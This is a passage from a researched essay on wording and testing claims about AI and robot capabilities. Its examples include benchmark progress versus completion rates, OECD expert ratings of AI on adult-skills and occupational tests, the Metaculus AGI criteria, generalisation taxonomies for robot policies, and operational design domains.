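Multiplying the test scores can also give too low a figure for the homes in the test. If 90% of those homes belong to the covered group and the robot covers the same homes for every subtask, it will finish the job there in 0.9 × 0.77, or about 70%, of attempts. A company that expected 47% would see better results than it predicted, and might not suspect that the figure for the whole city is 23%. To find out whether the robot covers the same homes for every subtask, evaluators can test all five subtasks in the same randomly chosen homes and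 record the results for each home.

Subtask tests also differ from the real job in how each step begins. A tester who wants to see a robot load a dishwasher will open the dishwasher properly first. In the full job, the robot has to start from whatever state its previous step left, perhaps with the door half open and a plate on the floor.

### Progress without completion

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a benchmark that shows how far apart partial and full success can be. The benchmark has 44 simulated tasks, each divided into subtasks. A subtask counts only after the robot has completed the ones it depends on. Each task has a fixed number of points split among its subtasks, with more for the important ones, and the average gives a progress score out of 100. The company tested policies in settings like those in the training data and in settings with changes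 such as new objects, lighting or backgrounds.

A policy called DreamZero scored 34.21 for progress in the training-like settings but completed only 4.85% of its attempts. In the varied settings, it scored 32.12 and completed 3.45%. On one memory task, it averaged 79 points but never succeeded. All four policies scored between 18 and 20 on a task with a screw, and none completed it. These points are useful to an engineer who wants to know where a policy gets stuck, but not to a homeowner who needs the screw put in.

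Progress scores can also hide a loss of reliability. The success rate of the strongest policy, X Square's own wall-oss-preview, fell by more than a third, from 53.9% in the training-like settings to 34.3% in the varied ones. Its progress score fell by only 16%, from 67.3 to 56.6. One of its worst results was on a task labelled "open_door", where success fell from 90% to 2.5% and progress from 94 to 36. The task descriptions suggest that the robot had to open a microwave, put a piece of fruit inside and close the door. The varied version had unfamiliar fruit, two extra objects and changes to the scene and the robot.

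The two measures can rank systems differently. GPT-6 Astra, which X Square also tested as a robot controller, completed 36.2% of attempts in the varied settings, slightly more than wall-oss-preview, but its progress score of 53.7 was slightly lower. With ten attempts per environment, these gaps are too small to show which system is better. GPT-6 Astra also needed over 30 seconds of processing time before each set of movements, and the simulation was paused during that time.

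X Square's tests with a mobile robot show how a sequence of subtasks can fail. The robot had to drive to a piece of fruit, pick it up, carry it to a basket, put it in and draw back its arm. The varied setting changed only the background and the table's appearance. The table below shows how many of wall-oss-preview's 40 attempts in each setting reached each step.

| Step completed | Training-like setting | Varied setting |
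|---|---|---|
| Picked up the fruit | 39 | 31 |
| Put it in the basket | 36 | 3 |
| Finished the job | 34 | 1 |

An evaluator who tested only picking would have seen success fall from 98% to 78% and concluded that the policy coped fairly well with new rooms. For π0.5, picking was instead the weak point in both settings. It picked up the fruit in only 14 attempts in the training-like setting and 15 in the varied one.

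Whether a policy can recover from a mistake also depends on how the mistake changes the scene. X Square trained another of its policies on recordings of real robots and ran it on matching real and simulated tasks. In one simulated attempt, the robot tried ten times before it picked up a spoon, and it still completed the task. Retrying worked because a failed grasp left the spoon much as it was. When the task was to put a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. A missed placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't handle folded glasses.

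The *X2Real Technical Report* gives a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.84 for progress scores and 0.74 for success rates. Both figures come from one policy on eight tasks, so they are limited evidence that the simulator would predict how other policies do in a real kitchen. X Square also built both the benchmark and the policy that scored highest among those it trained. However, the gap between progress and completion appears in every policy's results, so it doesn't depend on X Square's dual role.

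### The right movement on the wrong object

Even a single subtask can combine two abilities. To pick up the mug when asked, a robot has to choose the mug and then grasp it. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) measured these abilities separately in a simulation with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen on a table. They instructed a policy to grasp one of the objects and recorded whether the robot held the right object at the end, whether it had grasped any object at any point, and whether the gripper ended within 5 centimetres of the right one.

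They repeated the experiment with increasingly varied object positions and trained the policies afresh at each level. At the easiest level, each object stayed within its own 4-by-6-centimetre region, much as in LIBERO. At the hardest, the objects could be anywhere on a 35-by-50-centimetre surface. These are the results for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, over 100 attempts per level.

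| Where each object could lie | Held the right object | Grasped any object | Ended near the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm region | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies kept the skill of grasping but lost the connection between the instruction and the object. The results only partly support this, because the rate of grasping any object at all also fell, from 98% to 12%. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts with random placement. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 didn't help SmolVLA at the hardest level and helped π0.5 only slightly.

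In a more convincing experiment from the same paper, each object appeared in three of the five small regions during training and was tested in the other two. SmolVLA had seen every object and every region, but not those pairings. Its success rate fell from 44% to zero, and the share of attempts that ended near the right object fell from 100% to 2%. It still grasped something in 31% of attempts, compared with 57% before. If it had chosen at random among five objects, about a fifth of those grasps would have been of the right one. It probably went to places where the named object had been during training and picked up whatever was there.

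A tester who scored only whether the robot grasped something would have missed this. The study covers one movement in one simulator, but the same question arises with the Robot Olympics videos. A policy fine-tuned only to use a key can succeed without reading its instruction, and if there is only one key on the table, it doesn't have to choose between keys. Putting three keys on the table and naming one in the instruction would test whether the robot can also pick the right key.

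## How the wording of a test changes what it asks

Depending on the version, a robot can pass a test called "pick up the key" by picking up the only key on a table or by finding the right key among three. Someone who reads only the name could picture either version. In 2021, computer scientists who rated AI on a test of adult numeracy came to opposite conclusions, largely because they pictured different versions of the test.

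### One question, three readings

The computer scientists were working for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The survey's numeracy test has 56 questions about everyday situations, with tables, maps, graphs and pictures. Eleven experts rated each question from 0% (a confident no) to 100% (a confident yes), and four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI did the same the following year. According to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, five of the 15 experts had average ratings between 0 and 20%, and four had averages between 80 and 100%.

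One question that divided the experts shows a logbook of the miles a salesperson drove on work trips. The test-taker has to work out her expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts gave the question a high rating because they argued that developers could fine-tune a question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for one question but gave it a low rating because they doubted that a single system could answer every question in the test.

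The experts were therefore rating different claims:

1. For each question in the test, developers could build a system that answers it.
2. Developers could build one system that answers every question in the test.
3. Developers could build one system that answers every question in the test and similar questions outside it.

The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but the reverse doesn't hold. If developers built 56 programs that could each answer one question, the first claim would be true and the third could still be false. One of the optimists suggested a simple way to get from the first claim to the second, using a classifier to recognise each question's type and pass it to a program trained on that type. The experts thought this was feasible with enough training data, but the result would work only on PIAAC and would break if the tasks changed slightly. Requiring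 "one system" therefore adds little unless the requirement also covers questions outside the test.

The OECD had explicitly told the experts to think of one system for all the questions. Some still judged each question, or each set of similar questions, separately, since computer scientists are used to building systems for narrow problems. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* concludes that the two groups of experts seemed to agree that a set of narrow solutions could pass the test and that AI still lacked general mathematical ability. But because they rated different claims, one vote often decided the verdict on a question. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions.

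The original eleven also rated PIAAC's reading test, and their averages were closer together, at 46% to 100%. The same ambiguity affected these ratings. Some experts thought a program could answer certain questions by finding the passage worded most like the question. Others considered similar reading tasks beyond the test, which would require a system to interpret the text's meaning, and they tended to give lower ratings.

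The instructions also told the experts to assume that developers could spend no more than a year and USD 1 million adapting existing techniques. Without some limit, "AI can do this" could mean anything from "a current program does it today" to "a large research project might manage it eventually". The more optimistic experts said that over USD 10 million would be enough to develop systems that could master the reading test, but the pessimists replied that a general system needed technical breakthroughs, which a larger budget for adapting existing techniques wouldn't provide.

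### Clearer instructions, similar ratings

The OECD revised the exercise before the four specialists rated the numeracy test in September 2022. It gave them nine sample questions and more information about the skills that PIAAC is meant to measure. It also asked them to describe an approach that could handle all the questions at once, and to assume an effort the size of a major commercial AI project instead of the USD 1 million limit.

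The four experts found the task clear and had no trouble imagining a single system, but their ratings still differed. One was very negative, one was mostly positive, and two were in between. This time they disagreed about timing, because the revised wording didn't specify whether "can" meant now or after a year's work. Three of them reasoned that AI was close to passing the test, so a year of engineering would probably be enough. The expert with the lowest ratings judged the techniques as they stood that day, although he also expected AI to pass the test within a year.

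The group ratings changed little between the two rounds. The original eleven experts had rated AI 12 percentage points higher than the four specialists did on questions at the second difficulty level, and somewhat lower on the easiest and the harder questions. The OECD concludes that neither the new instructions nor the new expertise substantially affected the group ratings, but a comparison with only four people doesn't justify that much confidence. AI had also improved between the rounds, with new language models built for quantitative problems. If the clearer instructions made experts stricter about generality while this progress made them more optimistic, the two effects could have cancelled out.

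Ambiguous wording also makes results hard to compare over time. An earlier group of eleven rated AI on PIAAC in 2016, and according to the two sets of ratings, AI had become worse at numeracy by 2021. The OECD calls this implausible and suggests the two groups may have interpreted the exercise differently.

All of these ratings are now out of date. The experts expected AI to be able to answer every PIAAC question by 2026. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the OECD ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT models on PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that both did better than the average student in reading. Current general-purpose models can read a photograph of a logbook and work out the expenses without special training, and they can do far harder mathematics. The different readings of the travel question now lead to the same answer. The ambiguity mattered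 so much in 2021 because narrow systems could plausibly answer many of the questions and no general system could.

### Rating whole jobs

The OECD then tried tasks that seemed to leave less room for interpretation. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman point out that defining how general a system must be requires specifying every task it should master, within the test and beyond it. They proposed using practical exams that qualify people for an occupation. A weld or a manicure has value in itself, so it is useful to rate whether AI can do one even if the rating can't be generalised to other abilities. They chose 13 tasks from German and US exams in six occupations, including moving a partly paralysed patient from a bed to a wheelchair and back, and drafting an email about customer complaints.

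In July 2022, 12 experts rated how confident they were that AI, including robots, could do each of 13 tasks. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that the average rating for a task ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven experts gave the same yes-or-no verdict on nine of the tasks, but not on the other four, which included the manicure.

Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings than tasks with long ones. The experts' average confidence was 35% for the manicure, which had a short description, and 19% for chemical waving (a perm), which had a long one. A short description may make a task seem easier by leaving out the difficult parts. One exam task with a short description was to create a 3D computer model of an object, and an expert couldn't tell from the description whether the object was a cup or a car.

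Kalamova nevertheless warns against concluding that the descriptions biased the ratings. The tasks with short descriptions may have been easier. A manicure may need less dexterity than winding hair around rods, and it raises fewer safety concerns. The OECD could separate the two explanations by giving some experts a short description of the perm and others a long one.

The experts also filled in missing details with their own assumptions. They often contrasted a general-purpose system, which might not have the training for a particular job, with a specialised one, which might do the job well but cost more than a human worker. They noted that the perm task didn't mention the client's hair type, which affects how long the product must stay on. They distinguished controlled settings such as factories from unpredictable ones such as homes. One expert might therefore rate a purpose-built machine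 in a prepared room while another rated a household robot, and a reader couldn't tell this from the average rating.

The OECD also divided each task into subtasks and asked the experts which ones AI could carry out independently. In the cosmetology tasks, they thought AI could select the right materials and keep the workstation clean, but few thought it could place the rods correctly in a client's hair. They judged the physical steps of the manicure feasible overall, but their average confidence in the whole manicure was only 35%. The two questions had different answer formats, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the experts also said that errors can build up over a series of steps, which would make the whole job harder than one would expect from its parts.

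In a second study that September, the OECD asked experts to rate AI at one of three levels on each capability a task required, such as dexterity or language understanding. This created new ambiguities. Some experts didn't know whether to rate AI's dexterity in general or only in that task. Others asked whether to imagine a humanoid robot or specialised machines, or whether "better than humans" meant faster or more accurate. The OECD has since published five-level scales for nine abilities, with a short description of what AI can do at each level.

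### Three claims about doors

A claim about a robot's performance can be ambiguous in the same ways. An evaluator could write "the robot can open a door", "the robot can open any door" or "the robot opens 9 of 10 doors drawn from buildings it has not seen".

"Can open a door" is true if the robot can open at least one door. One success proves it, however many other doors the robot fails to open. The claim also doesn't specify how many attempts the robot needed. The robot in the earlier city example, which succeeded in 32% of attempts on average, would have a 98% chance of opening at least one of ten randomly drawn doors (1 − 0.68¹⁰).

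"Can open any door" literally applies to every door, so one failure disproves it, and testers could prove it only by trying them all. No person could meet this standard either, since some doors are locked or rusted shut. Readers therefore take the claim to mean "any ordinary door", but they may disagree about which doors are ordinary. A developer who claims "any door" rather than "a door" also invites other people to choose the door.

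"Opens 9 of 10 doors drawn from buildings it has not seen" is much more useful because it gives a score and the source of the doors. But a reader can't tell whether the robot tried ten doors and opened nine, or tried more and opened 90% of them. If it tried ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. All ten doors could also have come from one building. And "has not seen" could mean that the robot had never been inside the buildings or that its training data contained no recordings from them.

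### What a test statement must fix

For two testers to run the same test, its wording has to specify at least seven things. The table shows one way to specify them for a test involving doors.

| What to fix | Wording for a door test |
|---|---|
| One system or several | One robot with one policy, which nobody changes or retrains between doors |
| Preparation allowed | Any training data except recordings from the test buildings, and no practice there |
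| Domain of instances | Unlocked interior doors in the city's office buildings |
| Who picks the instances, and when | After the developers hand over the policy, an outside tester randomly draws 46 buildings and one door in each |
| Number of attempts | One at each door, and every attempt counts |
| Pass mark | The robot gets through the doorway within two minutes at 45 or more of the 46 doors |
| Human help | A person places the robot two metres from the door and gives the instruction, then does nothing more |

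Physical Intelligence's results show why the number of systems matters. The company fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore in its Robot Olympics, whereas a single later model, π0.7, did several. A video of the robot making a sandwich could look the same in both cases, but the buyer of a separately trained policy would need a new one for every further chore.

The tester should draw the doors after the developers hand over the policy, because developers who know the doors in advance can collect demonstrations at each one. The Robot Olympics lacked this safeguard because the company supplied its own door and lock.

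The pass mark of 45 doors out of 46 comes from the earlier calculation for 90% reliability, so passing is good evidence that a robot's true success rate is above 90%. But a robot with a true rate of 95% would fail the test about two times in three, and one with a rate of 99% would fail about one time in thirteen. To pass more of the good robots without passing more of the weak ones, the tester has to use more doors. The tester also draws one door from each building, so a small office counts as much as a skyscraper.

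A statement about what a machine can do can easily leave out human help. In Boston Dynamics' follow-up door video, the person who drove the robot into position was off camera. In the OECD's occupational study, experts could assume that somebody had converted the exam materials into a form that suited AI. That assumption is reasonable if an employer would also convert the materials, but someone then has to do the conversion and pay for it.

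Software can also provide help, which makes it harder to say what counts as the system. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, an AI agent gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with a harness that preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both are valid scores for GPT-6 Astra, but a test statement that names only the model doesn't account for the difference of about 36 points.

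### A "single unified system"

After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

Forecasters need a claim that someone can eventually judge true or false. An early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a forecasting website, therefore defines AGI as a "single unified software system" that can do four things:

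- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
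- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from visual input and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Metaculus defines "unified" as integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. The question explicitly excludes a set of specialised programs merely joined together. This rules out the classifier that one of the OECD's experts proposed and prevents forecasters from adding up the achievements of different systems. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the academic Ethan Mollick counted all the criteria but the Atari game as met in February 2026, three of the four. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Newer models can probably do all three, so his use of different models matters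 less than it once did.

The limits on preparation close other loopholes. A system can't do well on the SAT by memorising a large stock of past papers, and nobody can help it by typing out the questions. The limit on playing time stops developers from using unlimited practice to make a system good at the game.

A developer could still exploit other loopholes, such as connecting a language model to a separate game-playing program and having the model describe what the program was doing. This would fit Metaculus's example of a unified system but violate the purpose of the rule. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would decide by majority vote, so the outcome could depend on who they were.

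The training limits also have gaps. Developers may use any number of other mathematics problems that are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, and these might include thousands of close imitations. The Winograd test has no similar limit. The limit for *Montezuma's Revenge* covers hours of play, but the question has no rule about written walkthroughs or recordings of other players. The game's rooms are the same every time, so exploring them all shows that the system can learn this game but not how well it would learn others.

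Even "real-time play" is open to interpretation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's run of the puzzle game *Portal* using GPT-6 Astra. The game stayed paused while the model was processing. The full recording lasted about 24 hours, or about two with the pauses edited out. It isn't clear which figure would count towards a limit like the one in the Metaculus question. The model also received the character's position as data, which the requirement for visual input alone would rule out.

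Metaculus requires reliability only for the Turing test. The other criteria leave open how many attempts a developer may make and who chooses the SAT paper. Developers may also provide a "confident credible statement" instead of a demonstration, so they could try several papers and report the best result. Another Metaculus question, copied on a prediction market as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes among its criteria a robot that can assemble a model car, and a single demonstration is enough. A robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

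The four criteria have so little in common that a system that met all of them without special preparation could probably do many other things too. But the question allows special preparation, and the four tests have been public from the start. Metaculus could make such preparation less useful by adding a few tests that an outside panel chooses only after the developers have submitted their system.

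## Matching the claim to the generalisation shown

A precise claim can still be broader than the evidence for it. If evaluators tested a robot only on doors with lever handles, they don't know whether it "opens 90% of the unlocked interior doors in the city's offices". They can identify which features of the task they varied and how often the robot still succeeded, then word the claim to cover only those variations.

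An evaluator first lists the features that can differ between instances, such as the type of handle, the robot's starting position and the lighting, and notes whether the test varied each one, over what range and with how many values. The evaluator then includes the range of each varied feature in the claim and states the features that stayed the same as conditions. If a later test varies one of those conditions and the system still succeeds, the evaluator can widen the claim.

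After the initial trials in ContactBench, for example, Xiang and colleagues could claim only that their policies opened one particular door in slightly varied positions. After the tests with knobs that had to turn further, they could widen the claim for the one policy that adapted, as long as they reported its lower success rates, but not for the other three. Every version of the claim must be limited to the original knob diameter, because all four policies failed on the smaller knob.

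Varying test conditions one at a time supports a weaker claim than varying them together. In LIBERO-Plus, pairs of changes lowered performance more than their separate effects suggested, so a claim that a robot copes with dim light and a new starting position needs trials that combine both.

### Which features to list

An evaluator can list only the features they think of. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for policies that take camera images and a written instruction. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and sorts changes to the task by what they affect. A change is *visual* if the robot's initial camera images differ, *semantic* if the instruction differs, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be of more than one kind, so there are seven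 possible combinations.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Image | The plate is a different colour |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Movement | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Image and movement | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Instruction and movement | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Image and instruction | The instruction names an object's colour, and the colour changes |
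| All three | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

Within these combinations, Gao and colleagues define 22 narrower *axes*, such as camera viewpoint, object pose and the rephrasing of instructions. The seven combinations are exhaustive for this type of policy, but the list of axes is not, because the researchers drew it from problems in the literature. They expect others to revise it.

ContactBench's look-alike doors differed only in the movement they required. Such differences are easy to leave out of a claim because a photograph of the test doesn't show them.

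To try out the taxonomy, Gao and colleagues rebuilt a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public set of robot recordings. They trained OpenVLA, a smaller model called MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0 on that data, plus 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each of four tasks. They then tested the models on the four tasks and 55 altered versions, which covered 13 of the taxonomy's 22 axes. Each model attempted every original task and altered version five times, for 885 trials in total.

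The models did poorly on most axes. They generally did better with purely visual changes than with changes that required a different movement, except when the camera position changed. Semantic generalisation was mostly weak, even though all three models are built on language models. OpenVLA was the best at identifying an object from a property such as its colour, but it had trouble with other changes to the instruction. In a separate comparison, a policy with a much larger language model succeeded in 35% of trials with semantic changes, compared with 18% for a policy with a smaller one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

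Gao and colleagues also checked whether models that did well on one axis did well on others of the same kind. The average correlation between success rates on different visual axes was 0.84, but for different semantic axes it was −0.07. These figures are rough because they come from only a few models. Still, they suggest that one kind of test is not enough to support the claim that a model "follows instructions". A model that succeeds at "lift carrot and place on plate" may fail at "put the object that is in the sink on the plate", which requires a different kind of reasoning. Of the 15 earlier benchmarks and projects that the paper compares, 11 covered none of the five purely semantic axes.

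A second case study tested three policies on a two-armed robot, using 17 tasks, such as folding a dress, and 68 altered versions. One policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, comes from Google DeepMind, where several of the researchers work. It consistently made more progress on the tasks than the other two. For example, it coped when the instruction was in another language, while the others failed almost entirely. Only a claim about Gemini Robotics On-Device could therefore include a change of language.

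The axes a claim needs to cover depend on how people will use the robot. Gao and colleagues note that semantic generalisation matters a lot if people give a robot open-ended instructions, but much less if another program sends it a limited set of commands.

### A worked example

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous Point Policy*, used only videos of people to teach a robot with five-fingered hands to handle objects. For the main test, they trained one policy on 100 human demonstrations with each of five objects: a bottle, a box, a tennis ball, a towel and a teddy bear. These fall into four shape categories, because the towel and the bear both count as deformable or irregular. The robot had to pick up a single object and put it in a container that never moved. It made six attempts with each object from each of four starting positions on the table.

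The robot succeeded in 98 of 120 attempts (81.7%). The researchers then replaced each training object with one or two new ones, and the robot succeeded in 92 of 120 attempts (76.7%). The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. The robot did as well with the new bottles, boxes and towels as with the old ones, and all six extra failures came from the balls and bears. Two earlier methods, trained on the same human demonstrations, succeeded with the new objects in 3.3% and 0% of attempts, so the task was not easy.

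At most, these two sets of trials support roughly the claim that the policy can pick up a single object from one of four set positions on a table and put it in a fixed container about three times in four. The claim extends to new objects only if their shape is similar to that of one of the five training objects. The evidence for this comes from between five and ten new objects, all chosen by the researchers.

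Another test supports a slightly wider claim. When the researchers put objects at all four positions at once and named one object, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. The claim therefore doesn't need the condition that the object is alone on the table, but only for the training objects, because the paper reports no trials with new objects on a crowded table.

The paper's abstract says that the method generalises to "novel object categories", but the results don't support this, because every new object belonged to the same broad shape category as the training object it replaced. A mug with a handle or a pair of scissors would have been a better test.

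They also do not show that the policy can pick up objects anywhere on a table, since every trial used the same four positions. This gap is serious because SmolVLA's success rate collapsed in Emukpere and colleagues' simulation once objects could lie anywhere on the surface.

The phrase "similar in shape" also needs more detail. The main text says that the new objects differed from the old ones in size, colour and surface texture, but an appendix says they were similar in size, shape and appearance. The policy receives each object as its name and 128 points in space, so colour affects only the separate software that finds the object in the image. A new colour is therefore an easy change for the policy, but a new size may require a different grip. Publishing each object's dimensions would show whether the new objects were all about the same size as the old ones. If they were, the claim should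 include that as a condition.

The paper's headline success rate of 75% is broader still, because it averages the five objects with three other tasks: opening a microwave, sweeping with a brush and using a spray bottle. Kim and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of those three, so no single policy did all eight tasks, and the 75% measures a method for producing policies.

### New objects and new kinds of object

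A claim that a robot can handle new tennis balls needs different evidence from a claim that it can handle new kinds of object, and few tests collect both. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. In one of its simulated tasks, six objects from different categories lie in front of a two-armed robot, and the instruction names the one to lift. The researchers trained four policies on demonstrations from the benchmark, then tested them on familiar categories, on new objects from familiar categories, and on categories left out of the demonstrations. Each policy made 100 attempts in each condition. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot reached the named object, then the share in which it lifted that object.

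| Policy | Familiar categories | New objects, familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82% / 57% | 74% / 48% | 81% / 54% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76% / 17% | 70% / 9% | 67% / 18% |
| Motus | 41% / 10% | 45% / 6% | 63% / 9% |
| π0 | 34% / 4% | 32% / 5% | 34% / 5% |

For π0.5, the results support a claim that includes new categories, because it did about as well with them as with familiar ones. The claim should distinguish reaching for the right object, which π0.5 did about four times in five, from lifting it, which it did about half the time. It should also specify that "new" means new to InstructMove's demonstrations, because π0.5's earlier training on other robot data and the web may well have included some of the same categories.

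Small differences between the columns are weak evidence, because repeated evaluations varied by up to five percentage points. Motus also reached the named object more often in new categories than in familiar ones, which suggests that the objects in the three conditions weren't equally easy to find.

The researchers also kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction to π0.5. When they named a different visible object, the robot reached it in 72% of attempts, so it was using the instruction. But when they named an object that wasn't there, it reached for something else in 99% of attempts and lifted something in 66%. A claim that the robot "fetches what you ask for" should therefore specify that the object must be present. Otherwise, someone might rely on the robot to fetch a medicine that has run out and be brought a different one.

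Zhao and colleagues similarly describe their results as a diagnostic of how policies choose targets from language and carry out pick-and-place tasks, not as a comprehensive evaluation of general-purpose manipulation. They also say they haven't established that simulator scores predict real-world performance. They trained π0.5 on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations and tested it on a real robot with five objects. It reached the correct object in 34 of 50 attempts and lifted it in 18.

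### Claims tied to an environment

Developers of automated vehicles already state the conditions under which a claim applies. SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, calls these conditions the *operational design domain*. They can include the road types, speeds, weather and time of day for which a driving system is designed. A developer might specify motorway driving in dry weather and daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

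The standard also sorts driving systems into levels of automation from 0 to 5. A level 4 system can drive without a person ready to take over, but only within its operational design domain. A level 5 system has no such restriction. A shuttle that circles one campus and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4, so knowing the level is of little use to a passenger who doesn't also know the domain.

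A good operational design domain has boundaries that someone can check before relying on the system. A car's domain can exclude rain, for example, because a driver can see whether it is raining. A robot's domain might be lever-handled doors that open away from it in lit corridors, since a caretaker can tell which doors qualify. "All the roads on which the car drives safely" would be useless as a domain, because people could find out where it ended only by trying. An operational design domain describes what the developers designed the system for, so they still need tests from across the domain to show that the system works there.

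The OECD uses the environment more broadly in its five-level scale for robotic intelligence. At level 1, robots do simple, repetitive tasks in highly structured settings where nothing unexpected happens. Level 2 robots do predefined tasks in semi-structured settings and can handle some changes in layout or object position. Level 3 adds tasks with several loosely defined steps and moderate variation, such as a change in lighting or an unknown type of object. Level 4 robots adapt to changing conditions over long tasks, and level 5 robots do many complex tasks in unstructured settings.

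The OECD placed the state of the art at level 2 on both this scale and a separate scale for manipulation, where unloading a dishwasher is a typical level 4 task. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, it finalised these ratings in November 2024 and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. The ratings therefore predate π0.5, π0.7 and most of the other recent systems with relevant results.

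A rating on these scales marks the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably on every aspect of the ability, so a video of a robot emptying one dishwasher would not raise it. The rating also describes the field as a whole, so a company can't claim that its robot is level 2 just because the OECD gave robotics that rating.

The scales are easier to understand than a list of 22 axes, but each level combines several factors. The robotic intelligence scale covers task complexity, how abstractly people define the task, social interaction, ethics, the environment and uncertainty. A robot might cope with a cluttered, changing home but do only one simple chore there. A single level would hide that difference, so a claim about a particular robot should describe the task and the environment separately.

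### Rating the demands of each instance

Lists of conditions work well when new instances resemble the tested ones in obvious ways. They are less helpful for a language model, which may be asked a legal question and then a chemistry question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead describe each question by how much it demands of whoever answers it.

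They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A separate rating covers how hard it would be to guess the answer. A language model used written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all of these, and the researchers compared some of its ratings with people's.

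They then gave the questions to 15 language models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if its other abilities exceed the question's other demands. A claim based on these abilities can apply to questions that look nothing like those in the test. But an ability of 4 means a 50% success rate at level 4, so it doesn't justify claiming that the model reliably answers level 4 questions.

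To test the approach, Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each model to predict from the ratings whether that model would answer a question correctly. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. For comparison, they tried a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, and a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the question's words.

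| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

These are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures. They did better when the questions came from a new source, which is when a user most needs a prediction. On new benchmarks, the probabilities they predicted also differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. A benchmark average can't separate successes from failures because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

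Even so, the predictions got worse as the questions became less familiar. For o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands. If so, claims worded in terms of demands have the same limit as claims about doors, and evaluators can safely extend them only to combinations like those they tested.

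The ratings also show that a test's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. A claim that repeats the name of such a benchmark can therefore be wrong about both the ability and its level.

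A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. The 2025 version covers only language models and explicitly excludes robotics. Robots would need scales for physical demands, such as the precision of a grip or the amount of clutter, and somebody would have to check that these scales predict success on new instances.

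### Choosing the wording after the results

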